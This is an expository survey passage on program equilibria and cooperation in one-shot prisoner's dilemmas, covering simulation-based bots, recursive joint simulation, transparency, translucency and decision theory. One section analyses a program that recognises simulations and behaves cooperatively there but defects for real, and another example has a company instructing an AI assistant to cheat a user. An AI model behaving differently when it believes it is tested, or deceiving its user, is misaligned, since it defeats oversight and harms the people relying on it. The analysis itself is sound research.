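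The average number of simulations in a chain is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. When Filan objected that most of this work is wasted, Oesterheld suggested that a program that recognises the pattern could pick the length of the chain at random and work out the result without running every level.

Against an unconditional defector, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. At ε = 0.1, it averages 0.9 and the defector averages 1.4. Tit for tat and a defector get the same averages per round in the repeated game at δ = 0.9. Oesterheld pointed out that the two strategies are similar, since each starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's "last" move, although for the program the last round is a simulation.

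### How small ε must be

The likeness extends to the condition for equilibrium. Suppose that Column submits ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. When Column's program simulates Row's, it sees cooperation with probability q, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q overall. The two real programs draw their random numbers separately, so their moves are independent. Row's expected payoff works out to

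3 − (1 − 3ε)(1 − q) − (1 − ε)(1 − q)².

Row gets 3 by always cooperating. If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so no other value of q earns more. If ε is above 1/3, the first term becomes a gain, and it outweighs the second when q is close enough to 1. At ε = 0.4, for example, Row does best by defecting one time in six, which earns about 3.02 on average. Always defecting earns only 2.6.

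A player who defects rarely gains T − R each time and loses R − S whenever the other program also defects in response, which it does with probability 1 − ε for each unit of defection it could have seen. Rare defection therefore doesn't pay when

(1 − ε)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or equivalently 1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

This is the condition that stops a player from alternating against tit for tat, with 1 − ε in place of δ, and the threshold is again 2/3. The condition that stops a player from always defecting also carries over, and it requires 1 − ε to be at least 1/2.

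*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* restates Oesterheld's theorem for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where ε can be as high as 2/3. This matches the formula, since (4 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. The two players can choose different values of ε, and one can choose zero, because the recursion ends for both if either program sometimes cooperates outright.

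### Unconditional cooperators

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues treated such cooperation as a missed opportunity to exploit them. Oesterheld was less sure when he discussed it with Filan, because an opponent who looks like an unconditional cooperator may be part of a larger plan.

Oesterheld imagined a player who chooses at random from a list of programs. The first program always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with the program before it. An opponent that exploits the first program loses the cooperation of the second, so it may end up worse off overall. He didn't expect many people to submit such a list in a real tournament, and he thought most unconditional cooperators there would come from entrants who had misunderstood the game.

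A program needs to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A tit-for-tat player can test this by defecting in round 20 and observing the response. A program that moves only once can't run that test, and reasoning about a move it won't make leads to logical difficulties.

### Proof and simulation together

Players who work independently may choose different methods. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, since a simulation that finishes proves what the program does. If the program is randomised, however, the simulation proves this only for the one set of random numbers it used.

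Oesterheld's compatibility note shows that the methods can work together. When DupocBot meets ε-grounded FairBot, the argument is:

1. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot, so if DupocBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot does too.
2. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

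CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, needs only the first step. PrudentBot, however, requires a proof that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with one, so PrudentBot defects. At ε = 0.1, PrudentBot averages 1.4 and ε-grounded FairBot averages 0.9.

The note fixes this by relaxing PrudentBot's test. The new version requires a proof only that the opponent defects against the defector with probability at least θ, and the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. For example, when ε = 0.1, PrudentBot cooperates with θ = 0.9 but still defects with θ = 0.95. With this change, any two of the four programs are in equilibrium if ε is also low enough for the payoffs. These proofs ignore limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot.

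CliqueBot remains incompatible with all four, though ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with it with probability ε.

### Why one simulation is not always enough

Oesterheld also generalised the program to other two-player games. The programmer chooses an opening move and a rule for replying to the opponent's last move. The program plays the opening move with probability ε, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated move. This construction turns any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it.

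Many strategies need more information. Grim trigger depends on the whole record. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it also depends on the player's own last move. A program could get this information by running extra simulations, but then the process might never end.

Suppose that each program runs two simulations instead of one whenever it doesn't act at once. The first program starts two others, which can start four, and the tree usually grows faster than its branches end. If h is the probability that the process ends, then

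h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

because either the program acts at once or both of its simulations must end. When ε is below 1/2, the solution that applies is h = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the programs would finish only one time in nine.

This is a problem in three-player games, where the natural program would simulate both opponents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that one simulation is sometimes enough. In the paper's three-player dilemma, each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, and each defector keeps 2. The programs can pick one of the other players at random, simulate that player and copy the move. This sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. No player needs to know who defected first, because defecting punishes all the other players.

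In another of their games, it does matter who defected first. The players are two partners and a referee. Each partner either cooperates, which gives all three players 3, or defects, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. The referee can leave the payoffs alone or move 3 from one partner to the other. If both partners cooperate and the referee leaves the payoffs alone, everyone gets 6.

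A partner who defects alone gets 11, a gain of 5. Deterring this takes both a defection by the other partner, which lowers the offender's payoff by 3, and a fine of 3 from the referee. But a referee who simulates one partner and sees a defection can't tell whether that partner defected first or was punishing the other. Cooper and colleagues prove that no way of choosing whom to simulate and whom to fine solves the problem with Oesterheld's original program.

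### Recursive joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let the players watch the same simulation instead of running separate ones. They imagine a device that uses two AI agents' source code to simulate their encounter and shows both agents the result before they act.

If the device runs only one simulation, it doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The simulated agents have no screen to watch, so an agent who has seen a simulation knows that it is real. Since nobody will respond to its move, it does best to defect whatever it has seen. This is equivalent to a two-round game in which only the second round counts.

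The result changes if the simulated agents have the device too. To prevent an endless chain, the device refuses each request for a simulation with a small probability, such as 1 percent. The encounter then unfolds in this order:

1. The real agents face each other, and the device tries to simulate them.
2. If it succeeds, the simulated agents face the same situation, and the device tries to simulate them in turn. This continues until it refuses.
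3. The agents at the deepest level act first, having seen nothing.
4. The agents one level up see those moves and then act. Each higher pair sees all the moves made below it.
5. The real agents see the complete record and act last. Their moves alone determine the payoffs.

With p as the probability that the device runs a simulation, a simplified version of the researchers' pseudocode is:

```
history(row, column):
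    with probability p:
        record = history(row, column)
    otherwise:
        record = empty
    moves = (row(record), column(record))
    return record followed by moves
```

Only the last pair of moves in the final record is real. The function calls itself before either agent moves, so the deepest simulation starts last but its moves are recorded first.

The main theorem is that this one-shot encounter is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p, meaning that any set of strategies gives every player the same expected payoff in both games. The real agents act after exactly k simulated rounds with probability pᵏ(1 − p). In the repeated game, the payoff from round k + 1 has the same weight once payoffs are multiplied by 1 − p to get an average per round. The moves in each round depend on the same kind of record in both games, so the two averages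 are equal.

For example, suppose that p is 0.9 and an agent that always defects meets a grim-trigger agent. One time in ten, the device refuses the first request and the defector gets 5. Otherwise the grim-trigger agent has already seen a defection, and both get 1. The defector's average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, the same as in the repeated game. But in the repeated game a player collects payoffs in every round, while here the defector gets a single payoff of either 5 or 1.

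Because of the equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to programs that simulate each other, for any number of players. The thresholds for particular strategies carry over too, so grim trigger sustains cooperation if p is at least 1/2, and tit for tat does so if p is at least 2/3. The bad equilibria also carry over. Two agents might both defect at every level, or one might have to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations below it is a multiple of ten.

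Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because players would have to agree to use it and would refuse if they expected it to leave them worse off. That argument rules out outcomes worse than the ordinary game, but not lopsided ones. A player who would otherwise get 1 still gains from an arrangement that gives them only slightly more.

A known limit on the number of simulations has the same effect as a known last round. Suppose the device runs each of the first three simulations with probability 0.8 and never runs a fourth. The encounter is equivalent to a four-round game with round weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. An agent that has seen three simulations knows it is real and defects, so by backward induction, agents at every earlier level defect too.

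### What an agent inside the encounter should believe

An agent can see how many simulations are below it, but it can't see whether it is being simulated itself. Kovarik and colleagues calculated that, however many simulations it has seen, it should assign probability 1 − p to being real and pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels below reality. At p = 0.99, an agent about to act has a 1 percent chance of being the real one.

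Suppose that both agents use grim trigger and have seen only cooperation. An agent that cooperates expects a real payoff of 3. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real, but if it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and the real payoff is 1. The average payoff from defecting is therefore 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p, which is no more than 3 when p is at least 1/2. A player calculating from outside the game would find the same threshold. At p = 0.99, the average payoff from defecting is 1.04.

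Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities of this kind. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. Some philosophers think she should put the chance of heads at one half when she wakes, and others say one third. They disagree because her two wakings look identical to her. In recursive joint simulation, agents who act at different levels have seen different numbers of simulations, so most of the competing methods give the same answer. One method gives a different answer, but it also gives unusual probabilities in ordinary repeated games.

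The calculation assumes that an agent cares only about the real payoffs, even if it is being simulated. This is a natural choice for someone designing an agent to act in the real world, but an agent that valued its own simulated payoff would have more reason to defect.

### Programs that share random numbers

Cooper and colleagues found a way for programs to get the benefits of the joint device by running the simulations themselves. All the programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and simulates that many earlier rounds.

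Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so the count is two. To simulate the first round, a program runs all the players' programs, including its own, on the sequence with the first two numbers removed. They read 0.04 and make their opening moves. To simulate the second round, it removes only the first number. The programs then read 0.35 followed by 0.04, so each one simulates the first round before it moves. The real programs then respond to both rounds. Because everyone uses the same sequence, all the simulations of a given round stop together and produce the same moves.

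The number of simulations still grows exponentially with the count, but most are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, the average running time is finite. They can now react to the whole record, so they can play grim trigger or respond to several opponents.

This gives a full folk theorem. For any number of players, an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require joint randomisation. The players must agree on more than they do with the original program. They need the same source of random numbers and the same value of ε, and they may need to punish anyone who uses private random numbers to choose a move. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that programs with different values of ε would still halt, though their play would no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game.

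### What private random numbers cannot do

If no shared sequence is available, each program can use its own and pass it to the programs it simulates. Its simulations still agree with each other, but they may differ from another player's. For example, two players might both intend to punish a third for defecting, but only one might see the defection in its simulations.

This doesn't matter in the game with the referee, because each player's payoff there is a sum of separate contributions from the three players' moves. Two punishments therefore have the same average effect whether or not they coincide. A partner that defects with probability d gains 5d on average and loses at least 6d(1 − ε) on average from the two punishments, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

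Cooper and colleagues use a game about pirates to show where private numbers fail. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. The main outcomes are:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and at most one pirate hires a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
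- If one hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

The other two pirates can limit a defector's payoff to 9 if both hire a lawyer, but a single lawyer has no effect. With shared random numbers, their programs simulate the same defection and respond together, so full cooperation can be an equilibrium.

With private numbers, pirate 1 can write a program that defects three times in four. Each of the other two independently detects this in simulation with probability at most 3/4. Even if each hires a lawyer whenever they detect a defection, both hire one only nine times in sixteen, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are above the 10 from cooperating, so the agreement breaks down.

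More elaborate simulations can do better in some games. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 2 could submit a program that always returns $4, while player 1's program simulates it and sends the $3 only if the simulation returns $4. But with only one simulation, player 2 does better by sometimes keeping everything. If its program keeps all $6 with probability 1/4, player 1 sends the money three times in four and player 2 averages $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 can't average more than $2.

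Cooper and colleagues proved that no such refinement works for the pirates if programs use the other players' code only by running it. The proof excludes programs that threaten never to halt. A program can be written to defect only when its own chain of simulations is deep, and an opponent can detect this only by running a still deeper chain. Pirate 2 must therefore often run a deeper chain than pirate 1 to deter pirate 1, and pirate 1 must often run a deeper chain than pirate 2 to deter pirate 2. These requirements can't both be met. Tennenholtz's text comparison therefore supports outcomes that simulation with private random numbers can't. Researchers don't yet know exactly which outcomes simulation can support.

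### Whether a program can recognise a simulation

All these results require that a program behave the same way in a simulation as in the real encounter. If Row's program could always tell the difference, it could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real encounter. Against ε-grounded FairBot, it would then get 5 every time and its opponent would get 0.

Imperfect recognition has a smaller effect. Suppose Row's program recognises a share s of Column's simulations and always cooperates in those. Column then misses some defections, just as it would with a higher ε. Row gains nothing from occasional defection as long as (1 − ε)(1 − s) is at least 2/3. At ε = 0.1, cooperation survives if Row recognises no more than about 26 percent of simulations. This limit rises to one third as ε approaches zero.

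In the formal program game, a simulated program receives the same kind of input as the real one and no other information. Kovarik and colleagues describe a practical case that comes close to this. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does, and they authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each sends her a program that takes the amounts from earlier simulations and returns a new amount. Cecile runs the recursive simulation and donates the amounts that the real programs return. If her computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its answer will move any money.

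They also consider the objection that a conscious agent could always tell that it was real. This may or may not be true of humans, but an AI agent receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulation can in principle supply the same stream. Developers already test many simple agents that can't distinguish a test from actual use.

The more an agent interacts with the outside world, the harder it is to simulate convincingly. If Alice's and Bob's agents had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems and everything the agents could look up there. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest asking, for each task, whether an agent capable of doing it can still be simple enough to simulate without its noticing.

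## Theorems and arguments about one encounter without full access to code

CliqueBot, DupocBot and ε-grounded FairBot all need access to the program that the opponent will run, which few players have. A customer may be able to test a company's software but not read its code, and two people who meet once can judge each other's intentions only from their faces. With less access, cooperation in a single encounter depends on how likely the other player is to notice a planned defection, or on how similar the two players are.

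### Changes that the other player can't see

Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to partial transparency. Each program receives a set of probabilities over the programs its opponent might have submitted, instead of the opponent's code. These probabilities depend on the program the opponent actually submitted. Under full transparency, that program gets probability 1. If the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits, they give no information about the opponent's program.

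A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any input it might receive and any move, there is another program that makes that move on that input and looks the same to the opponent's program. For example, if each program reads only the first 50 lines of the other's code and later lines can override them, a player can keep those 50 lines and add a 51st that makes the program defect.

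Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that nobody chooses a program or a move at random. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium, and that Row's plays a while Column's plays b.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to b in the original game. Row can switch to a program that plays x on its current input and looks the same to Column's program.
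3. Column's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays b. Row now gets the payoff of x against b.
4. In equilibrium no switch pays, so a must already be a best reply to b. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
5. Conversely, players can reproduce any pure Nash equilibrium by submitting constant programs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, even if only one player has undetectable deviations. If that player is Row, steps 1 to 4 show that Row defects in every pure equilibrium. Column also defects, because cooperating would earn 0 and "always defect" would earn at least 1.

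The condition is demanding because every group of programs that look alike must include at least one program for each move. Full transparency doesn't meet the condition, since every program is in a group of its own. Testing a program from outside is an intermediate case. If Column can try Row's program only on a fixed list of inputs, Row can change what the program does on all other inputs. Such tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish the real encounter from a test, which the simulation results also require.

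When some deviations are detectable, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot to this setting. The new version adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level, such as 0.9. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, because the real opponent may be one that it could not prove would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always supports more outcomes, because transparency changes the programs' inputs as well as what they can detect.

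### When only one player can look

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games where one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes everything. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

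| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice walks out. Suppose instead that Bobble shares some of the code and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant. In one equilibrium, Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, while Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Bobble has no reason to change, because it gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, which earns it $150,000 one time in six. Alice has no reason to change either, because simulating spares her a 7 percent chance of losing $100,000, which is worth the $7,000 she pays. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out also remains.

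When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates at the same rate. At a price of $3,000, she still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, and Bobble defects only 3 percent of the time. Above $20,000, Alice would be better off walking out than playing this equilibrium.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a result about games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. If that player could commit to a move, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium. In these games, if ties don't complicate the simulator's replies and simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it.

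The prisoner's dilemma isn't such a game. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to the move it has seen, which in the dilemma is to defect, so the simulated player has no reason to cooperate. Submitting a program that copies the simulated move wouldn't help the simulator, because the other player couldn't check that program and wouldn't notice if the simulator replaced it with "always defect". Alice's case is easier because she is happy to cooperate with a cooperator, and only Bobble is tempted to cheat.

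Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, two partners can earn 100 each from a business, after which the first partner protects the money with a four-letter password. The second won't risk guessing it, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if cheap simulation reveals the password to the second partner, that partner will steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business.

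These results assume that a simulation predicts even the outcome of a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probabilities. In that paper's trust game, Alice gains 20 if a robot cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. If refusing to trust the robot is worth 0 to her, she does best to trust it whenever it defects less than one time in six. The robot's owner could choose a defection rate just below that, leaving her almost no gain to justify the simulation.

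### Seeing only how similar the programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, players submit programs that each receive a single number, a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ. In the simplest case, each program has a threshold θ and cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both players choose θ = 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds the threshold, so both always cooperate.

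Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so Row's program cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, and Column's only if it is at most 0.9. Row defects 20 percent of the time and Column 10 percent. In general, Column's cooperation falls half as fast as Row's.

The paper uses a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player G and defecting gives oneself 1, so each player gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If Row lowers its threshold to 0.9, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.1 × G, so it doesn't benefit if G is at least 2. The paper proves that when G is at least 2, two thresholds are in equilibrium if they are equal and between 0 and 1, or if both are so low that the programs always defect.

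The same reasoning applies to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, although they don't have this form. Near full cooperation, Row gains T − R for each unit of its own defection and loses R − S for each unit of Column's. For full cooperation to be an equilibrium, Column's defection must therefore rise at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3 as fast as Row's. The same ratio determines whether alternating does better than always cooperating against tit for tat. Here Column's defection rises only half as fast as Row's, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Thresholds up to 2/3 are equilibria, because a player gains less by defecting when the opponent already defects some of the time. At θ = 2/3, each player cooperates two times in three and averages about 2.56.

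If the noise doubles, the players can get the same results by doubling their thresholds. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because only a program that cooperates unconditionally would always cooperate.

With a suitable measure of difference, similarity can support any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, so the measure does the checking that CliqueBot does in its own code. For more natural measures, the paper proves that both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. This result requires that the game is symmetric and that each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. The measure must also treat the players alike, be lowest for copies and give little information when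 it is high.

The paper also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. Each network chose a curve instead of one of two moves, and the closer the curve was to a reference curve, the more it counted as cooperating. Each network's payoff was −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. All 26 runs that began with random networks ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already cooperates with similar networks, and random networks rarely do.

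In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Partial cooperation resulted in 26 of these runs, and the average across all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training but lost some of that cooperation once they adjusted to each other. They also learned from the initial training to distinguish copies from random networks, which is easier than recognising a trained opponent that would exploit them.

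### Intentions that may leak

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players whose plans may leak, rather than programs. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other, which brings a small reward but costs the firm being sued much more. Each firm must discuss its plan with its board, and the plan may leak in time for the other firm to sue in response. If suing earns 1, being sued costs 10 and plans leak 20 percent of the time, a firm that plans to sue gains 1 but loses 2 on average from the response, so both firms do better not to sue.

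Ordinary game theory assumes that a player who considers switching moves expects everyone else's moves to stay the same. The players Halpern and Pass call translucent may expect the others to switch too.

The required chance of detection is easy to calculate. Suppose that Row expects Column to cooperate, but that Column will notice with probability α if Row plans to defect, and will then defect as well. Row gets R by cooperating. By defecting, Row gets P if Column notices and T otherwise. Cooperating is at least as good if

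R ≥ αP + (1 − α)T, or equivalently α ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. Grim trigger has the same threshold for δ, because in both cases a defector gets a weighted average of T and P. In the repeated game, the weight on P is the share of the total that comes from rounds after the defection. In the single game, it is the chance that the other player finds out before moving.

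Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, allow for doubt about whether the other player intends to cooperate. In their version of the dilemma, a cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a benefit b. If β is the probability that the other player intends to cooperate and α is the chance that a defection is detected, cooperating is rational when αβb ≥ c. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is α ≥ (1 + β)/(4β). At β = 0.8, for example, the chance of detection must be at least 56 percent, and below β = 1/3 even certain detection isn't enough.

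This calculation depends only on the player's beliefs, which can be false. Halpern and Pass prove that rationality rules out little when players may hold any beliefs about how others would respond. Even if all the players are rational, believe that the others would remain rational whatever they themselves did, and so on, a player can make any move that survives a process of elimination. The process repeatedly removes moves whose best possible payoff is below another move's worst possible payoff. Cooperation survives because it can earn 3, while defection can earn as little as 1. Defection also survives, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either move.

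Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. The players sit at separate computers, so the true chance of detection is zero. In their account, players bring beliefs from everyday life, where others often can tell what they intend. The published version of *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern 2016) cites evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that subjects in a prisoner's dilemma put the chance of detection as high as the formula requires.

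### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier had used the word "translucent" in a similar way in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked which disposition a rational person would choose. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move with the highest payoff, and so defects in every one-shot encounter. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem to be constrained maximisers too, and defects against everyone else.

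Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoffs are:

- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

If half the population is constrained, p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, constrained maximisers average 1.75 and straightforward maximisers 1.6. If q rises to 0.4, constrained maximisers do worse, averaging 1.7 against 1.8. When nearly everyone is constrained and constrained maximisers always recognise each other, they do at least as well as straightforward maximisers only if q is at most 1/2. This means they must detect at least half of the straightforward maximisers they meet, which is the same threshold as for translucent players.

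Gauthier concluded that if choosing a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too, even in an encounter where defecting would give a higher payoff. The economist Ken Binmore rejected this in *Playing Fair* (1994). He replied that the argument assumes people can commit in advance to a way of playing and that others can reliably see the commitment. Defection still dominates if either assumption fails, and if both hold, the players are in a different game, as critics also say of program games.

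Binmore is right about the prisoner's dilemma as game theorists define it. Gauthier's argument can still apply to people, but only to the extent that they can commit themselves and recognise each other's dispositions. How far they can do either is an empirical question. The best disposition would be to look like a constrained maximiser and defect. If everyone could deviate in this way without being detected, nobody would have reason to trust appearances.

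### Superrationality

In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a reason to cooperate that requires no detection. He argued that if a problem has one rational answer, all rational players will find it, so in a symmetric game they will choose alike. They should therefore cooperate, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1. He called players superrational if they reason this way and assume that the others do too.

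Superrational players all use the same strategy, but they may make different moves if that strategy is random. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who offers twenty people a chance at a billion dollars. Someone who sends a telegram wins the money only if nobody else sends one. The superrational strategy is for each person to send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38 percent chance that exactly one arrives.

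Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma by letter with twenty acquaintances. Each had to choose one move to play against all nineteen others, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 or $0 per pair. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator earned $15. Each would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.

The trial shows that the definition is little help to a player who must decide whether the others are superrational. The six cooperators assumed too much about the people they were playing, and each would have earned more by defecting. The trial doesn't refute the definition, since Hofstadter could say that the defectors weren't superrational.

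### The dilemma as a Newcomb problem

The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dispute was part of a more general one. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a player can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise.

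Lewis described two prisoners who can each take or leave $1,000. Each also gets $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs, in thousands of dollars, of 1,001, 1,000, 1 and 0. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another prisoner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis argued that this difference is inessential, because one way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of that person in the same situation and watch. If the two prisoners are enough alike, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's, even if nobody looks at it beforehand.

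Two theories of rational choice conflict in such cases. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as Row with probability m, whichever choice Row makes. On the evidential theory, the expected payoff is 3m for cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m for defecting, so Row should cooperate if m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. For a near-copy with m = 0.95, cooperating yields 2.85 and defecting 1.2. In Lewis's version with the million dollars, any m above 50.05 percent is enough.

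Causal decision theory treats the other player's choice as something Row can't affect. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, so the theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy of Row.

Defenders of the evidential theory point out that cooperators who play their copies end up with 3 and defectors with 1. Causal theorists, including Lewis, reply that if the copy's move is held fixed, a player gets more by defecting than by cooperating. A friend who could see the copy's move would advise defecting whether the copy had cooperated or defected. Binmore instead answered the argument about twins by arguing that if two players must choose alike, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

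The two theories agree about translucent players, because a plan to defect, if leaked, causes the other player to defect. They also agree about submitting programs, because the choice of program affects what the other program sees. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids the philosophical problem by studying the people who make that choice. A causal reasoner can therefore submit CliqueBot and still defect when playing against a copy of itself in person.

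### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take the evidential side. They study idealised learning agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, and so predict their own actions too. Such an agent can discover that its actions tend to match another agent's, perhaps because the two share a design or have found the same solution. It then treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. In a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

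This cooperation comes from the evidential rule, which Meulemans and colleagues build into their agents and defend as rational. A causal reasoner with the same predictions would defect. Their main theorem is that if an agent's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world and of itself, its behaviour converges to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best choice given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions match the others'. Convergence takes experience, so the theorem doesn't establish how two agents will play in a first and only encounter.

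They also prove that, before any learning, agents that give simpler worlds a higher probability always expect some connection between their own behaviour and their surroundings, because a world that contains similar agents has a shorter description. The theorem guarantees only that the connection is positive, and a weak one won't produce cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even an evidential reasoner defects unless the chance that the other player will match its choice is at least 5/7.

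## Tournaments and evolutionary models of rules that react to past moves

The folk theorem shows that many rules can be in equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it gives little help to a player who doesn't know which rule the opponent will use. In 1979 Robert Axelrod studied this problem by inviting researchers who had written about the game to submit computer programs and having the programs play each other.

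### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each entry played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the entry with the most total points won.

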